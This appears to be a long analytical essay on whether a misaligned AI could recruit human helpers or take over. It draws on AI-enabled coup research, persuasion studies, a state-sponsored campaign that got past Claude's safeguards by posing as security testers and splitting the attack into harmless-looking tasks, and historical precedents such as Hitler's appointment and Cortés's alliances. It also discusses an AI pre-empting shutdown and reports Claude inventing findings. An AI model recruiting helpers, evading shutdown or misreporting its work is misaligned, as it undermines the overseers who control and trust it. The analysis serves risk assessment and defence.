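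How much one helper matters depends on the job. One employee can leak a model's weights even if everyone else at the company keeps them secret, but nobody can run a power station alone. If the AI needs at least three helpers among the 100 people rather than one, its chance of getting them falls from 63 to about 8 percent. If it needs two particular people, such as engineers who must both approve any transfer of the weights, its chance is one in 10,000. Companies can therefore reduce the danger considerably by ensuring that nobody can do the most damaging things alone.

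The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of finding an argument that persuades a tenth of the people who hear it, and otherwise persuades nobody, each person still has a 1 percent chance of helping on average. The chance of getting at least one helper among 100 people falls from 63 to 10 percent, because the AI usually persuades nobody. But the chance of getting ten or more rises from less than one in a million to about 5 percent. If copies of one model use the same argument on everybody, the AI may therefore be much more likely to recruit many people, even though it is less likely to recruit anyone at all.

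### Helpers who mean well

People can also cause this kind of harm with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any one of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

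Suppose ten researchers each have a copy of a model's weights and are considering whether to publish them. Publishing would do harm, which we score as −1. Each researcher estimates the score with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Each has a 16 percent chance of publishing by mistake, but there is an 82 percent chance that at least one of the ten will, and the others cannot then take the weights back.

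To remedy this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgement alone. If the ten researchers voted and published only when a majority agreed, the chance of publication would fall to about 0.2 percent.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. People who act alone can also do a great deal of good. When one person is enough to raise the alarm or stop a test, having more people able to do so makes containment more likely. If any of 100 employees could have halted OpenAI's hacking test in June 2026, and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that somebody would have stopped it was 63 percent. It would make sense for companies to let one person pause a system but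 require several to release it, provided that false alarms aren't too disruptive.

### One operator in place of ten

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the fullest public account of people using AI agents in an attack. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

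The human operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into technical jobs that looked harmless on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing a program to exploit it and using the program to break in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing Claude's findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check what it produced. For instance, it claimed to have login details that turned out not to work.

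Several security experts doubted this account. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were standard and that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would help others detect the attack. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, another researcher, calling the story "a marketing stunt".

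Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared the traces privately. He also agreed that the attack was not fully automatic. People had built the software that directed Claude, and he called this the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

That estimate is the most important one for the fourth premise, and it comes from a company with a commercial interest in how capable its product looks. But even a smaller saving in labor would matter, because each person an attacker doesn't need is one fewer who might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police.

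The method also seems to have spread. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, had adopted it. A Russian espionage group used it to automate the search for new openings as defenders closed old ones. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

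Another Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They are presumably a tiny fraction of its accounts, which supports the idea that few people misuse AI. But 832 is a large number if one capable attacker is enough, and the count leaves out people Anthropic did not catch and people who used another company's models.

### Whether an AI could talk people into helping

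Attackers and leaders have their own reasons to use an AI, but an AI would have to persuade, pay or deceive other people to get their help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested how persuasive current models are.

In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

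Forty-three of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI normally produced 294 words in under a second. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

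In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

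Giving pennies to a well-known charity is very different from helping a hostile AI. The participants risked nothing, and nobody warned them against the persuader. An employee asked by an AI to steal its weights would risk prison by agreeing, and might report the request. The experiments also measured average changes, from which we can learn little about the rare person who would agree to something extreme.

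However, persuasion that fades within months can still last long enough for someone to carry out an act that takes an afternoon, and an AI could keep talking to a likely recruit. People also can't rely on recognising a machine, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages looks more promising, but it would work only on systems that people still controlled.

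### Novices in a biology laboratory

An AI could also make its helpers more capable. Many people worry that chatbots will let untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this worry. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus.

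Half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the laboratory methods or told them which materials they needed.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) |
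| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3 percent | 68.8 percent |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not quickly turn most novices into virologists. It is much weaker evidence that they provided no help, because only nine people completed the core tasks. The data are consistent with people who had AI being anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as people without it. Those with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

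The result also provides little evidence about helpers who already have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists rather than relying on novices. Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used its models for research that could be useful for both biological weapons and medicine. It does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, safeguards on the stronger models limited a researcher studying bird flu to weaker ones, which Anthropic judged had given only limited help. But Anthropic says that although it was sure its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, it can no longer be sure of this for its newest systems.

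### Seizing power with fewer people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of these might refuse. If AI systems do those jobs instead, the plotters need far fewer people.

Suppose a coup succeeds only if 20 officers obey, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If the plotters can replace the officers with machines and need only two engineers, each just as likely to obey, the chance that both obey is 81 percent.

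Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways people could use AI to stage a coup. A head of state could replace much of the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. An executive at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the government later buys. A few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to plan the coup and hack their opponents. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI systems assisting coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems so that the institutions can check each other.

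This argument is a problem for the limited-threat claim even if the AI never disobeys its owner. Everyone else would face a system that ignored their objections and controlled the country's weapons. A leader who had replaced his soldiers with AI would also have few people left who could stop it if it turned against him.

He would know this, however, so he would have a strong reason to keep some people in charge of the machines. For now he would also depend on human workers to run power stations and data centres, and they could go on strike. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on what AI would let plotters do.

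### Culprits whom police know how to pursue

Defenders of the limited-threat claim can reply that human helpers also make an AI easier to catch. People boast, quarrel and make mistakes, and police have long exploited this. Investigators can also use methods that don't work on a model, such as arresting the person who pays for its servers or offering that person a lighter sentence for giving up the passwords.

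The cases Anthropic describes give this reply some support. The Chinese group kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday, which helped the company identify it. A French-speaking criminal who used Claude to help steal data exposed the address of one of his servers. Anthropic could ban both from its service and share what it knew with the authorities.

Bans and arrests have limits, though. The operator of the platform for virologists was back within days of being banned and soon had new accounts under fresh identities. A state is unlikely to hand over hackers who work for it, and a company can keep a dangerous system running without breaking the law. Punishment also comes after the harm, so it helps against a lasting catastrophe only if the threat of it deters people beforehand. That threat might well deter an employee who is thinking of stealing a model's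 weights, but it cannot deter a contractor who believes that an ordinary company has hired her to install servers.

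## Dangerous actors that societies misjudged

Some people knowingly help a dangerous actor, expecting to use him against their rivals and control him afterwards. A small group of German conservatives expected this when they made Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933. Historians know how that bet and several like it turned out. They can also ask what people knew and assumed at the time, who could have stopped the danger, and why those people did not act together.

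### How German conservatives brought Hitler into office

Germans had successfully combined against Hitler only nine months earlier. Paul von Hindenburg, an 84-year-old field marshal, beat him in the presidential election of April 1932 by 53.0 percent to 36.8, according to Facing History's *1932 Election Results* (2022). Social Democrats and Catholics voted for Hindenburg, a monarchist whom many of them disliked, because nobody else could win. The Communists ran their own candidate, who got 10.2 percent. The strategy kept Hitler out of the presidency, but it made the defence of the republic depend on Hindenburg alone.

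The parties did much worse in the Reichstag, the German parliament.

| Party | Seats in 1928 | 1930 | July 1932 | November 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi | 12 | 107 | 230 | 196 |
| Social Democrat | 153 | 143 | 133 | 121 |
| Communist | 54 | 77 | 89 | 100 |
| Catholic Centre | 78 | 87 | 98 | 90 |
| German National | 73 | 41 | 37 | 52 |

In November 1932 the Nazis and Communists together held 296 of the 584 seats in the Reichstag, so no government could win a majority without one of them. The Social Democrats and Communists together held 25 more seats than the Nazis, but the Communists aimed their propaganda mainly at the Social Democrats. Chancellors had to govern by presidential decree, which gave great power to the few people President Hindenburg listened to.

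Franz von Papen became German chancellor in June 1932, and General Kurt von Schleicher replaced him in December. Brecht (1967), in *Arnold Brecht on Paul von Hindenburg, Franz von Papen*, recalls that both men thought the best way to overcome Hitler was to tolerate his party and attack only the left, including the Social Democrats. Schleicher also believed that a share in government would tame the Nazis, as it had earlier moderated the Social Democrats. This was a reasonable inference from one case, but the Nazis were a very different party. Beck and Jones, in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, add that Schleicher never wanted Hitler himself to be chancellor.

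By the end of 1932 the Nazis seemed to be in decline. They lost 34 seats in November, and their chief organiser, Gregor Strasser, resigned his offices in December. The historian Henry Turner, whose work Beck and Jones summarise, thinks the party was close to collapse until 4 January 1933. On that day Papen, who wanted to bring Schleicher down, met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne.

Schröder later described the conversation under oath in *Banker Kurt Baron von Schröder's Report on a Meeting*. By his account, Papen proposed that he and Hitler lead a government together. Hitler answered that he would be chancellor and that Papen's followers could be ministers if they supported his changes, which included removing all Social Democrats, Communists and Jews from leading positions. They reached agreement in principle. So Papen knew a good deal about what Hitler intended when he continued negotiating.

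Schleicher meanwhile decided to fight the Nazis and asked Hindenburg for emergency powers to dissolve the Reichstag and govern without it. Hindenburg's state secretary, Otto Meissner, points out in *Otto Meissner, State Secretary in the Office of the Reich President* (1945) that Papen had suggested the same policy a few weeks before and that Schleicher had sharply opposed it. As chancellor, each man was ready to confront Hitler, but each undermined the other. Hindenburg refused the powers, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January.

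Hindenburg still hesitated to appoint Hitler. Meissner says Papen won him over by arguing that the other right-wing ministers would restrain Hitler, and that the Nazis might start a civil war if they were shut out again. Meissner and Schröder gave their accounts to American investigators after the war, and both had reason to shift the blame onto Papen. Other evidence supports their sequence of events, but what anyone said in private is less certain.

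Outsiders had little idea what was coming. The New Zealand Herald (1933) reported on 30 January that the Nazis would apparently accept Papen as chancellor. Hindenburg appointed Hitler the same day.

Hitler's cabinet contained only two other Nazis, and Papen boasted that within two months he would have Hitler cornered so tightly that he would "squeak", according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive. Papen focused on the number of Nazi ministers and overlooked the powers they held. One of the two, Hermann Göring, took over the interior ministry of Prussia, the state where most Germans lived, and with it the Prussian police.

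Less than two months later, Hitler's position was almost impossible to challenge. A decree of 28 February suspended basic legal protections after a fire in the Reichstag building. The Enabling Act of 24 March let the government make laws without parliament. Ludwig Kaas, the leader of the Catholic Centre, persuaded most of his deputies to vote for it, partly because he feared Nazi violence. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only party left. In June 1934 Hitler's men murdered Schleicher and Herbert von Bose, Papen's press chief.

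Historians disagree about how much the conservatives' choices mattered. George Mosse thought German culture would probably have produced Hitler or something like him anyway, in which case a united front could only have delayed the disaster. Beck and Jones reject this, as do Turner and Heinrich August Winkler, who emphasise that Hindenburg's circle still had other options in January 1933. Turner's case looks strong for that month, because the Nazi party was doing so badly.

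It is also unclear how far the conservatives misjudged Hitler and how far they wanted what he offered. Papen hoped to replace the republic with an authoritarian state and regarded the Social Democrats as enemies. People who want a dangerous actor to defeat their opponents have a motive to believe they can control that actor.

### Tlaxcala's bargain with Cortés

Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and two years later Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, fell. Fewer than 1 percent of the people who besieged the city were Spaniards, according to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Most were Nahuas, like the Aztecs, and many had been subjects of the empire. The popular version of the story attributes the victory to Spanish steel, horses and courage.

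The most important ally was Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés in September 1519 and then joined him. By then they had seen what the Spaniards could do. A map that their Otomi neighbours painted later in the century shows horsemen beheading local people. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food and shelter.

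The Tlaxcalans misjudged what would follow a victory, though their decision was sensible given the conquests they knew about. In Mexican politics a dominant city demanded tribute but usually left other cities to run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect a foreign king to rule them directly. Carballo rejects the idea that they were traitors, since they owed the Aztecs no loyalty.

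The best chance to stop Cortés came in the summer of 1520. According to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*, he lost two-thirds of his men when he fled Tenochtitlan on 30 June. He barely reached Tlaxcala. The new Aztec ruler, Cuitlahuac, tried to rally all the native kingdoms against the survivors. McCaa (1995) writes in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan ruler, argued forcefully for staying loyal to Cortés, and won. If the Tlaxcalans had accepted the Aztec offer, Cortés would probably have had nowhere to recover.

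Smallpox then killed both leaders. It had arrived that spring with a second Spanish force, which came to arrest Cortés for disobeying orders. The historian Francis Brooks has called the epidemic mild, but McCaa compares Spanish and native sources and concludes that it was several times deadlier than smallpox in Europe, though it killed fewer than half the population.

The deaths of rulers in the epidemic may have mattered as much as the total death toll. A new Aztec ruler normally secured the obedience of subject towns by raiding them. Cuitlahuac died after 80 days in power, and his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time for such raids. Cortés told the Spanish emperor that local people were asking him to choose replacements for their dead chiefs. He was writing to justify his conduct, so he may have exaggerated, but the epidemic clearly weakened the leaders who could have organised a common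 defence.

By February 1521 the empire had split. Three cities had ruled it together, and warriors from one of them, Texcoco, helped the Spaniards besiege another, Tenochtitlan, according to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*. The alliance around Cortés was still shaky. When the city's defenders captured 68 Spaniards in late June, about a tenth of those present, tens of thousands of his allies went home. Most of them evidently felt little commitment to Cortés, but they came back in July, when hunger and disease had weakened the city and their help mattered.

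Spain did not control Mexico after Tenochtitlan fell. Military campaigns in and around the former Aztec empire continued for another 26 years, and native soldiers still outnumbered the Spaniards who fought beside them. The Spaniards' opponents therefore had decades to unite, but they never did. The Tlaxcalans spent much of that time negotiating privileges for themselves.

### Whether the conquistadors are a precedent for AI

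Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, uses these events to argue that an AI starting out in one laboratory could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, which many people assume it would have to do. In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that Cortés, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean all started with small forces and modest technological advantages. He describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The newcomer defeats one rival at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

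Suppose a force of 1,000 doubles in size with every victory. The first opponent could have stopped it with a few thousand soldiers, but the eighth faces an army of 128,000. All eight would have done better to fight together at the start, yet each of the later ones could hope that the earlier ones would stop it.

Before reading several histories to test his view, Kokotajlo recorded his expectations in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*. He guessed that, of the four technologies he ranked, steel armour had been the most useful to the Spaniards and guns the least. After his reading, he reported that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth version, and that native allies made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. He says his overall opinion did not change.

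The conclusion perhaps should have changed a little. If 98 or 99 percent of the army was Mexican, then a large coalition defeated the Aztecs, and a small foreign force ended up in control of that coalition. That is still a worrying precedent, but the outcome depended much more on the choices of local people. An AI that could find no allies like the Tlaxcalans would be in the position Cortés was in on the night he fled Tenochtitlan.

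Critics object that disease, rather than skill, destroyed the American empires. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, and that an empire ten thousand times the size of the invading force would still outmatch it by a thousand to one after losing 90 percent of its strength to an epidemic. The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds only if an empire's strength falls in proportion to its population. If an epidemic kills the people who give orders and hold alliances together, the survivors may be unable to use the strength they have left. McCaa's evidence about dead rulers supports the critics on this point. An AI would have no epidemic to help it unless it caused one, but a war or financial crisis might disrupt governments in a similar way.

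The other two precedents also need qualifying. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, but the Incas had just fought a civil war, and several peoples they had conquered joined the Spaniards. Albuquerque governed Portugal's possessions in Asia and received fleets from Lisbon. He seized ports such as Goa and Malacca but failed to take Aden. The Portuguese came to dominate important trade routes but ruled little of the land behind the ports.

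When an audience member asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led one of them into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. He died, and only four members of the expedition are known to have reached Mexico.

### What the Japanese police knew about Aum Shinrikyo

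Unlike Papen and the Tlaxcalans, the Japanese police who investigated a gas attack in 1994 did not know whom they were dealing with, although between them they held much of the evidence.

On 27 June 1994, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land case against the cult. Seven people died at the time and an eighth in 2008. The police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. They found chemicals in his house, and newspapers reported that he had produced the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller, although sarin cannot be made that way.

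In July, villagers near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of a foul smell. The police collected soil there, and in November a laboratory found traces of a chemical that sarin leaves behind. A newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, and the cult hurriedly destroyed most of its stock and disguised its factory. The police finally planned a large raid for 22 March. Aum learned that a raid was coming and released sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

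Several things had kept the police from acting sooner. Each prefecture had its own force, so one investigated Matsumoto, another was responsible for the compound, and a third was looking for a lawyer who had disappeared with his wife and baby in 1989 while preparing a case against the cult. No national body could take charge of all three investigations. Aum was also a registered religious organisation, and the police were wary of seeming to persecute a religion, as the Japanese state had done before 1945. Making sarin was not in itself a crime until parliament banned it in April 1995. The following year, parliament gave prefectural forces more freedom to work outside their own areas.

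The connections are much easier to see now because we know which of the many leads were important. Still, the soil samples gave the police nearly four months' warning. Hugging Face and OpenAI also each held part of the evidence about the July 2026 attack, but they put it together in only a few days because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and both companies wanted the answer.

Aum also shows how a slow attempt at containment can bring on an attack. The cult struck when it did largely to disrupt the raid. An uncooperative AI that could read its developer's shutdown plans might have a similar reason to act first.

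The outcome also gives the limited-threat claim some support. The raids went ahead, and by mid-May the police had arrested the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The police acted much too late for the victims, but they prevented a lasting catastrophe.

### The Chilean coup of 1973

The Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973 and held power for more than 16 years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden loss of control to an AI. The plotters coordinated in secret, and the government could do little once the coup began. Chin notes that people carried out the whole coup, but suggests that an AI could one day organise something similar remotely.

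The comparison works better for the speed of the coup than for its secrecy. Chileans had plenty of warning. A tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in June, and in August a majority of the lower house of parliament accused Allende of breaking the constitution. Some of his democratic opponents welcomed the coup because they expected the generals to hold elections before long, a mistake much like Papen's. The generals already commanded the country's weapons, whereas an AI would first have to get control of some.

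### Two movements that conservatives turned against

Finland faced a similar danger at about the same time as Germany. The Lapua Movement began in 1929 as a campaign against communism. Its members kidnapped left-wing politicians and drove some to the Soviet border. In July 1930, about 12,000 supporters marched through Helsinki. Many conservatives sympathised, and parliament banned communist activity that autumn.

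Finland's Lapua Movement lost support after its members kidnapped a former president, Kaarlo Juho Ståhlberg, in October 1930. In February 1932 armed supporters gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded a new government. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative who owed his election partly to the movement, ordered them home in a radio broadcast and promised not to punish ordinary participants. The army and most of the volunteer militia obeyed him, and the rebels gave up within days. The government then banned the movement under a law that parliament had passed to suppress communists.

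In Belgium, Léon Degrelle's Rexist party won 21 of 202 seats in 1936 with about 11.5 percent of the vote. The government banned his planned march on Brussels. In April 1937 he forced a by-election in the capital to show how popular he was. The Catholic, Liberal, Socialist and Communist parties all supported a single opponent, Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland. Days before the vote, the head of the Belgian Catholic Church told the faithful not to support Degrelle. Degrelle lost by 76 percent to 19, and his party kept only four seats at the next general election.

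Svinhufvud in Finland and the Catholics in Belgium each gave up a possible ally whose aims they partly shared, which Papen refused to do. Their judgement doesn't deserve all the credit, because they also faced weaker opponents. Degrelle's share of the vote in 1936 was about a third of Hitler's in 1932, and Finland and Belgium suffered less from unemployment than Germany.

Timing is part of the difficulty. In 1928, when the Nazis held only 12 Reichstag seats, the other parties could have formed a united front while sacrificing little, but it seemed unnecessary. By 1932 the need was obvious, but the parties had far more to lose by governing together.

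Containment left some of the danger in place. Finnish communists lost their political rights while the government was still trying to satisfy the Lapua Movement. A coalition had kept Degrelle out of power in Belgium, but after Germany occupied the country in 1940, he collaborated and later led Belgian volunteers in the SS.

### Weapons that Iraq did not have

Societies can also act firmly against a danger that does not exist. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned the following month and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway, and the war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 people. An American-led team then searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in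 1991.

The agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes partly because they had underestimated them before. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further advanced than the agencies had believed. Analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake, and they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Saddam Hussein added to their suspicion by keeping his neighbours unsure what weapons he had, mainly to deter Iran.

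Some people were partly right. State Department analysts doubted the claims about Iraq's nuclear program, and France and Germany wanted to give the inspectors more time. But American leaders had decided that waiting was the greater risk.

People who were slow to notice one AI incident might overreact to the next. If governments shut down data centres over a false alarm, they could do serious harm and find it harder to get support for a necessary shutdown later.

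### Why failures are easier to remember

These cases don't show how often societies misjudge dangerous actors, because there is often little to write about when containment works well. Historians have written thousands of books about Hitler and very few about extremists whom the police arrested early or voters ignored.

The effect can be large. If a share $f$ of dangerous actors escape containment, and people remember a share $r_F$ of those failures and $r_S$ of the successes, then the share of failures among remembered cases is

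$$\frac{f\,r_F}{f\,r_F+(1-f)\,r_S}$$

Suppose 100 dangerous actors appear and societies contain 90 of them. If people remember all ten failures but only one in ten successes, they will remember ten failures and nine successes. Containment will then seem to fail 53 percent of the time, though the true rate is 10 percent.

Adding Finland and Belgium does not correct this, since people cite them because containment worked there. A fair estimate would need a list drawn up without regard to outcome, such as every extremist party that won seats in a European parliament between the wars. Even that list would leave out groups that the authorities broke up before they could stand for election, and it would count as contained some parties that were never going to be dangerous.

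Cases where societies overestimated a danger are also easily forgotten. People remember an unnecessary war, but nobody keeps a list of precautions that turned out to be pointless. That makes it hard to say whether societies are generally too complacent or too fearful.

The selection problem weakens Kokotajlo's argument less, because he claims only that a small force can sometimes end up ruling a much larger society, and one clear example is enough to show that. Estimating how likely this is would also require counting the expeditions that starved.

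### How far the comparison with AI goes

A defender of the first premise can reply that the Nazis, the conquistadors and the members of Aum could form shared intentions and recruit other people into them, which AI systems supposedly cannot do. If that ability made these groups dangerous, we can learn little about machines from their history.

Shared intention among followers mattered in Germany and Mexico, but it explains only part of the outcome. Hitler never won more than about 37 percent of the vote in a free election. He became chancellor because Papen wanted to beat Schleicher, Communists and Social Democrats treated each other as enemies, and Hindenburg would not give Schleicher the powers to resist. Cortés had a few hundred committed companions, but most of the army that won his war was there to defeat the Aztecs. He and his Tlaxcalan allies intended to win together but had incompatible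 ideas of what would happen afterward.

To benefit from divisions like these, an AI would need to offer several rivals something each wanted more than it feared the AI. Meta's Cicero did this in the game of Diplomacy, and Goldstein's bargaining model requires only that each side expects to gain. Copies of an AI could approach opposing governments or companies at the same time, and each government or company would worry about what the others would accept.

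The defender's reply is stronger on keeping power. Once Hitler was in office, hundreds of thousands of storm troopers helped him intimidate everyone who had expected to restrain him. Without them, Papen's plan might conceivably have worked. An AI that gained a position through careless allies would need some substitute, such as control of weapons or essential services. The agents that got into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had no such substitute.

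People also have ways of controlling AI systems that nobody had over Hitler or Cortés. A developer can read an agent's written reasoning, revoke its access or stop thousands of copies at once, as long as the copies run on computers the developer controls. But an AI with enough hardware could multiply in hours, while the Nazis took four years to grow from 12 seats to 230, and their opponents had three national elections in which to respond.

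The closest parallel to Papen would be a company or government that gave great authority to a system it did not fully trust in order to beat a rival, confident that its own staff could keep the system in check. Papen had a majority of the ministers, but they could not restrain the Nazis, who controlled the police. An organisation that relies on human supervisors could test whether they have any real power by having them try, without warning, to withdraw the system's access while it is working and the business depends on it.

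## Dangerous technologies that societies misjudged

Societies have misjudged technologies as well as people. Some physicists dismissed atomic power as impossible, companies insisted that leaded petrol was safe, and governments relied on a biological weapons ban without any way to verify compliance. The limited-threat claim depends on people noticing a danger from AI, agreeing on a response and carrying it out, and mistakes like these could stop them at any step. People also make the opposite mistake of restricting things that turn out to be harmless.

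### Rutherford, Szilard and atomic power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester about 25 years of research on turning one element into another. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the journal Nature's report of the meeting, records him warning anyone who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

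Rutherford had good evidence for doubting that atoms could be a practical source of power. Physicists had recently learned to split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. A proton accelerated through 250,000 volts released about 70 times its own energy if it split a nucleus, but only about one in a billion did. The beam therefore used over ten million times as much energy as it produced. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) compares this with making antimatter in a particle accelerator to fuel an engine. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford also knew how much energy the nucleus held and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace.

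It is less clear how much he meant to rule out. In one version of the speech, he referred only to "the means at present at our disposal". But his biographer quotes him as believing that people would probably never control atomic energy on a commercial scale. The evidence about proton beams supported only the first statement.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He later recalled that he was crossing a street when he thought of a method that needed no beam. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings the reaction would split about 10²⁴ atoms at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

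Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, because of a published figure for the mass of helium that turned out to be wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He could not raise the £2,000 he wanted to test the elements one by one. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than 12 years after Rutherford's speech.

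Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in 1934 and probably split it without realising. The delay in recognising fission may have been fortunate, because Germany might otherwise have started work on a bomb years before the war.

Szilard was less successful at keeping research secret. In early 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish results about chain reactions, which would work only if every group complied. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in April, and within days two scientists in Hamburg alerted the German military.

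Like Rutherford's measurements, tests of AI systems show only what current methods can do. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of programming agents cooperated badly, but other methods might produce agents that cooperate well. This doesn't mean we should believe every speculative warning. People remember Szilard's idea because it worked, and have forgotten many that didn't.

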